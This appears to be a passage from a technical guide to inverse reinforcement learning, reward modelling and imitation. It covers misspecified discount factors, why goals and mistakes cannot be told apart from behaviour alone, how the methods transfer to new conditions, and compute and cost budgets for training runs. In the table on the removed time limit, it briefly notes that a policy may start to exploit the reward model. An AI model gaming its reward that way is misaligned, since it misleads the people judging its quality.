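The assumption that demonstrators always act optimally tolerates very little error. Boltzmann rationality, a noisy-choice rule in which people choose better actions more often, tolerates at least moderate errors. Maximum causal entropy falls between the two. None of the three tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong model of what actions lead to. These results assume unlimited data, so more demonstrations would not help.

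With the wrong discount factor, a program can mistake impatience for a preference. Suppose players build a quick hut worth 5 points instead of a proper house worth 10 that takes ten minutes longer. They discount rewards by 10% a minute, so the house is worth only 10 × 0.9¹⁰ = 3.5 points to them when they choose. A program that assumes a discount of 1% a minute will infer that the house is worth at most 5 / 0.99¹⁰ = 5.5 points. Similarly, if the program wrongly assumes that players who built with oak also had sandstone in stock, it may infer that they prefer oak.

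Developers can repeat the inference with several plausible discount factors and compare the resulting policies. If the policies differ in ways that matter, a few direct comparisons from the demonstrators may show which discount factor fits best. This tests only for errors the developers thought of.

### Goals and mistakes in the same behaviour

An obvious remedy is to have the program learn people's mistakes along with their goals. In 2018, Armstrong and Mindermann proved, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that behaviour alone can't separate the two. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

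1. An explanation of behaviour has two parts: a reward R, and a planner p that turns rewards into policies. It fits if p(R) is the policy that we observe, π.
2. Take any reward at all. A planner that produces π regardless of the reward also produces it for this one. Every reward therefore fits the behaviour perfectly when paired with a suitable planner.
3. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve this. One very simple explanation is a perfectly rational planner with a reward of 1 for doing whatever π does and 0 for anything else. Describing this takes hardly more than describing π itself.
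4. Any explanation that fits can generate π, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of π. The absurd explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be, and the true one may well be more complicated.

For example, if a player's walls are always crooked, the player may like crooked walls or be bad at building straight ones. Or the player may want the straightest walls possible and always do the opposite of what would achieve them. Additional recordings of crooked walls would fit all three explanations.

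To choose between them, developers have to add assumptions about people, such as that they usually pursue what they say they want. Most of these assumptions are reasonable, and people make them about one another all the time. The proof shows only that developers can't derive these assumptions from behaviour alone.

Reward modelling has the same problem, since a comparison is also behaviour. If judges always choose the longer summary, they may value detail or be mistaking length for quality. Reward modelling makes it easier to ask them which, because the judges are already involved, but researchers still have to make an assumption about when to believe their answers.

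### When matching the behaviour is enough

None of this matters much if the aim is only to do what the demonstrators do. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, for instance, can match the expert without finding the right reward. Google Maps can still suggest the routes drivers will take if its reward combines their tastes with their habits.

This defence works only if the program uses the reward with the same assumptions that produced it. If the program has inferred that Alice hardly cares about her paper but makes many random slips, it can reproduce her behaviour only by including the slips. An agent that pursued the inferred reward without them would never write the paper.

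The situations must also stay similar to those in the demonstrations. Two of the main reasons to infer a reward are to transfer it to new conditions and to do better than the demonstrators. If a project gives up both, cloning is worth considering instead, unless the project needs the practice that IRL provides.

### The same house under new conditions

Suppose a team trains three agents to build village houses, one with each method. All the training villages are made of oak, and the players worked under a short time limit. Three things could then change.

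| Change after training | Imitation | Reward modelling | IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The oak is in a different place in the agent's stock | The clone may pick up whatever is in the old place | The policy may do the same, but it can learn the new place by practising on the old reward | As for reward modelling, if the reward concerns the house and not the key presses |
| The village is made of sandstone | The clone probably builds in oak | The policy builds in oak if the reward model learned "oak" instead of "matches the neighbours"; new comparisons can correct it | The same risk; new demonstrations can correct it |
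| The time limit disappears | The clone still rushes | The policy can build a better house, until it starts to exploit the reward model | If the program ignored the time limit, the reward treats the players' shortcuts as preferences |

A learned reward helps with these changes mainly if the agent can train again afterwards. Once training has stopped, a policy can fail as badly as a clone when the materials move, however good its reward was.

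The sandstone village is harder for all three methods. In the training data, "use oak" and "match the neighbours" always led to the same house, so the data gives no reason to prefer either rule. The simplest remedy is to include a few villages of other materials from the start. If it's too late for that, reward modelling may be the easiest method to repair, since people can recognise a mismatched house without building one.

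These comparisons are inferred from how the methods work, because no published study appears to have trained all three on the same task and then tested them under the same change.

The closest comparison is probably by de Haan and colleagues, who gave GAIL and the clones the same misleading information on Hopper, a task with a simulated one-legged robot. The clones did badly, but GAIL learned about as well as it did without that information, presumably because practice exposed the false cue. GAIL needed around 1,500 attempts, while the team's own remedy for cloning needed only tens. In the Atari games, GAIL never did better than chance. The team did not test reward modelling. The misleading cue was also present throughout training, so the experiment doesn't show how any of the methods would perform if the task changed later.

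## Planning a run: compute, order of methods and a worked budget

When more than one method would work on a task, the choice depends on cost. For a language model, most of the cost is people's time and computing. Developers have to measure people's time on the task itself, but they can estimate the computing before training.

### Counting operations

A language model does nearly all its computing by multiplying numbers by its parameters and adding up the results. Each parameter therefore costs about two operations per token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives the standard estimates for a model with N parameters:

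- Reading or generating a token takes about 2N operations.
- Training on a token takes about 6N, because working out how to adjust the parameters costs twice as much as reading the token.

Some large models use only part of their parameters for each token. For these, N counts only the active ones.

The compute a method needs depends on how many times each token passes through a model. SFT trains on each token, which takes 6N. In reinforcement learning with a judge as large as the policy, the policy generates the token (2N), the judge processes it (2N) and the policy trains on it (6N), for a total of 10N. Adversarial IRL also trains the judge. In the basic version of RAL, Bou and colleagues' adversarial method, each rollout adds one reference answer to the judge's training batch, plus the rollout's own answer if its format is valid. This adds 6N to 12N, bringing the total to between 16N and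 22N.

Suppose the model has 8 billion parameters and every answer is 1,000 tokens long. Ten thousand demonstrations contain 10 million tokens, so one pass of SFT takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations. A reinforcement-learning run of 1,000 steps, with 128 prompts per step and 8 rollouts per prompt, produces 1.024 billion tokens.

| Method | Operations per token | Tokens | Total operations | Compared with one SFT pass |
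|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, one pass over 10,000 demonstrations | 6N | 10 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ | 1 |
| DPO, one pass over 10,000 comparisons | 8N | 20 million | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 2.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, fixed judge | 10N | 1.024 billion | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ | 170 |
| Adversarial IRL, judge retrained throughout | 16N–22N | 1.024 billion | 1.3–1.8 × 10²⁰ | 270–375 |

Most of the difference comes from the number of tokens. Reinforcement learning uses only 1.7 times as much compute per token as SFT, but this run processes about 100 times as many tokens.

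The total is realistic for a small research project. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives figures for a training run with a method called ReLIFT, which took 500 steps with 128 prompts per step, 8 rollouts per prompt and about 3,000 tokens per rollout. That run comes to about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, without a judge.

### What the estimate leaves out

A KL penalty requires a reference model to process every rollout, which adds 2N per token. Without a judge, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 8N per token with no reference model and 10N with one. Adding the judge brings the example to 12N, or about 205 times the compute of an SFT pass. *sGPO* (2026) also gives 10N without a judge, but notes that software overheads make the real figure higher.

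The estimate also omits some of the compute used by attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones. The omitted compute grows with the length of the text. For a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, which are typical for this size, it adds under 2% to the estimate at 1,000 tokens but about half at 30,000.

Training the initial reward model is a minor omission. One pass over 10,000 comparisons takes about 9.6 × 10¹⁷ operations, or two SFT passes.

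The estimate for adversarial IRL may be too high for models that reason at length, because RAL's judge processes only the answers. If 800 of the 1,000 tokens are reasoning, the total falls to between 164 and 184 times the compute of an SFT pass. Bou and colleagues also trained the judge on only 256 examples per step in their multiplication task, compared with 1,024 rollouts.

Agents can split their compute between generation and training very differently. In the worked example, generation accounts for a quarter of the policy's own compute and training for the rest. *Divergent Paths* (2026) reports 89% for generation and 11% for training in an agent of about the same size, which implies that the agent processed about 24 tokens for every token it trained on. One reason is that the program discarded any group of rollouts that all received the same reward. For such an agent, stopping hopeless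 attempts early saves far more compute than speeding up the training step.

### From operations to money

An H100, a widely used data-centre chip, can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Suppose SFT achieves 40% of this speed and reinforcement learning 10%. Reinforcement learning is slower because generating text one token at a time leaves much of the chip idle. A project should replace both assumed percentages with its own measurements. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the rental price of an H100 at $2.95 an hour on 28 November 2026.

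Pay for labelling varies too much for a standard rate, so the table uses an assumed rate of $20 an hour. It also uses assumed times of 30 minutes to write a 1,000-token answer and 8 minutes to compare two such answers. A demonstration therefore costs $10 and a comparison costs $2.67.

| Item | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing 10,000 demonstrations | 5,000 of people's time | $100,000 |
| Making 10,000 comparisons | 1,333 of people's time | $26,700 |
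| SFT, three passes | 1 on an H100 | $3 |
| Training a reward model, one pass | 0.7 on an H100 | $2 |
| Reinforcement learning, fixed judge | 228 on an H100 | $670 |
| Adversarial IRL | 364–501 on an H100 | $1,070–$1,480 |

Reinforcement learning needs 170 times as much compute as one pass of SFT but costs no more than buying 67 demonstrations. Adversarial IRL uses the same demonstrations as SFT, so it is worth trying if it improves the model more than another 110 to 150 demonstrations would. Even at $0.50 per written answer, the lowest of the older prices that Raghavendra and colleagues cite, 10,000 demonstrations would cost over seven times as much as the reinforcement-learning run.

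Chip prices would have to change a lot to affect this. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a median advertised price of $3.53 for the same week in October, but the gap between the two prices changes the run's cost by only $180. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* suggests prices could fall. Newer chips aren't necessarily cheaper to use. A B200 rented for $9.52 an hour in late November, so it saves money only if it does the work more than 3.2 times as fast as an H100.

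### What would change the choice

If a model writes the demonstrations, the $670 run would be by far the largest expense. Raghavendra and colleagues paid about $0.0023 for each mathematics answer from GPT-4o and $0.0011 for each of its preferences, at February 2025 prices. Ten thousand answers would cost $23. Such a project should find out how well SFT and DPO work before paying for rollouts.

Demonstrations may also be free, as the grant abstracts were for Bou and colleagues. At each step, their 32-billion-parameter generator wrote 1,024 abstracts, and the judge trained on 3,072 examples, a third of them replayed from earlier steps. The judge had 235 billion parameters, but only about 22 billion were active for each token. If a typical rollout had 1,000 tokens of reasoning and a 700-token abstract, 2,000 steps took up to 1.7 × 10²¹ operations. At the prices and speeds above, that would cost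 about $14,000, over a third of it for the judge. One pass of SFT over the same abstracts would cost about $6.

Compute costs rise in proportion to the model's size, but the cost of people's time stays the same whatever the size. Suppose a project spends $23,000 on people and expects to need five reinforcement-learning runs, including failed ones. The five runs would cost about $3,400 in total for the 8-billion-parameter model. For a model with about 55 billion active parameters, they would cost about $23,000, as much as the project spends on people.

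Practice could be the limiting factor for the village house. At the human players' average of 391 seconds per house, 1,024,000 rollouts would take 111,000 hours of play, or nearly 13 years in a single copy of the game. Running many copies would shorten the wait, but they cost money. A physical robot can't practise on that scale, so robot projects need methods that learn from far fewer attempts.

### Why demonstrations usually come first

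Judgements can improve a policy only if some of its attempts are worth preferring, and demonstrations make such attempts more common.

In Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments with DPO, the base model often answered mathematics questions with a single word or phrase. Training it on ten thousand preference examples encouraged some step-by-step working but didn't teach it the required format. Moving less than 10% of the budget to SFT fixed this and improved results on a set of school mathematics problems by 15–20%.

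Too many demonstrations can also waste money. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT worked about as well as 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT. The researchers varied the relative prices, so that demonstrations cost from ten times as much as preferences to a fifth as much. Spending more on preferences after some initial SFT was better in most cases, but not when demonstrations were much cheaper. They used only offline methods and models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the best split may differ for reinforcement learning.

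### InstructGPT and later pipelines

The best-known example of this order is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and trained the model in three stages, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

| Stage | Training prompts | What people supplied | Compute for the largest model, in petaflop/s-days |
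|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | About 13,000 | Written answers | 4.9 |
| Reward model | 33,000 | Rankings of four to nine answers per prompt | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,000 | No new labels | 60 |

A petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. Pre-training GPT-3 had taken 3,640 of them, so SFT and reinforcement learning together added less than 2%.

Reinforcement learning took 12 times as much compute as SFT, compared with 170 times in the worked example. The ratio is lower largely because Ouyang and colleagues made 16 passes over the demonstrations. With 16 passes, the ratio in the worked example would be about 11.

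A simple compute estimate can be far too low. Their SFT examples averaged about 450 tokens, and at that length the 6N formula gives 1.1 petaflop/s-days, less than a quarter of the reported figure. Padding every example to the maximum of 2,048 tokens would explain the difference, because the formula then gives 5.1 petaflop/s-days.

Rankings made good use of the labellers' reading time, since nine ranked answers give 36 comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model on all the comparisons for a prompt together, so it had to process each answer only once. This also prevented the overfitting they had seen when they shuffled the comparisons into one dataset. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, partly to save compute and partly because training one with 175 billion could be unstable.

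Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to the original GPT-3's 85% of the time, and to the SFT model's 73% of the time. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. Labellers who had supplied no training data had similar preferences.

These results show that rankings can greatly improve a model that has already learned from demonstrations. But the SFT model was not given extra demonstrations of equal cost, so we can't tell whether rankings were the best use of the money.

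Ouyang and colleagues used the reward model to choose their final SFT model, because held-out prediction error would have been a poor guide to when to stop training. That error began to rise after one pass through the data, but further passes still improved both the scores the reward model gave and people's ratings.

The standard pipeline that Zeng and colleagues described in October 2026 keeps this order. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* reports that running the stages in sequence worked better than combining them. One mixed method in the paper trains on seven rollouts and one expert answer for each problem.

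Many projects now start from an open model whose developers have already done the first stage. Bou and colleagues generated the grant abstracts with Qwen3-32B, whose output could already fool many specialists, and began adversarial training without any SFT on real abstracts. A project that starts from a model this capable may need few or no demonstrations of its own.

### A procedure for choosing

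1. Rule out any method for which people can't supply the data.
2. Time a few people as they demonstrate and compare, and measure the cost of a rollout. These figures show which resource will run out first.
3. Have the starting model make about 50 attempts. If none is worth building on, collect demonstrations before comparisons.
4. Train with each remaining method on two sizes of dataset.
5. Have people compare the results without knowing which model produced them.
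6. Extend the method that gains the most per unit of the scarce resource.

Suppose the team with the 8-billion-parameter model has $30,000 and people who can both write and judge answers. At the prices above, it could plan to spend the money like this:

| Item | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 1,000 | $10,000 |
| Comparisons for training | 4,200 | $11,200 |
| Blind comparisons for testing | 1,050 | $2,800 |
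| Compute | Five long runs, some short ones and a reserve | $6,000 |

With SFT alone, the team could buy about 2,700 demonstrations and still afford the testing. A pilot can show which plan is better before the team spends most of the money.

| Method | Smaller dataset | Larger dataset |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 500 demonstrations | 1,000 demonstrations |
| SFT, then reward modelling | 250 demonstrations and 1,000 comparisons | 500 demonstrations and 2,000 comparisons |
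| SFT, then adversarial IRL | 500 demonstrations | 1,000 demonstrations |

The smaller datasets each cost about $5,000 and the larger ones about $10,000. Because the methods share data, the whole pilot needs only 1,000 demonstrations and 2,000 comparisons, for $15,300. The four long runs add at most $4,300.

A much smaller pilot would make reward modelling look worse than it is, because Gao and colleagues' reward models needed about 2,000 comparisons to do much better than guessing. A team that can't collect that many could use an existing AI judge instead, after checking its judgements against people's.

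For each method, raters who supplied none of the training data compare answers from the versions trained on the larger and smaller datasets, on new prompts and in random order. They then compare the two best models directly. With 150 comparisons in each of these four matches, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. The testing takes 80 hours and leaves 450 comparisons for the final model.

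If the larger version wins 52% of the time with SFT and 65% with reward modelling, more demonstrations probably help little, while the mixture is still improving. If the mixture also wins the direct match, the team should buy the other 2,200 comparisons in its plan. If SFT wins and is still improving, the remaining money would pay for about 750 more demonstrations.

Measuring gain per dollar makes sense here only because the team can buy more of everything. If the same few experts must write all the answers and make all the comparisons, the team should measure gain per hour of their time instead. Adversarial IRL may then look much better, since it uses more compute to get more out of the same demonstrations.

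The best method can also change as the data grows. PARED beat SFT with 500 demonstrations but lost to it with 4,000, so the team should reserve some testing time to repeat the direct comparison whenever its dataset doubles.
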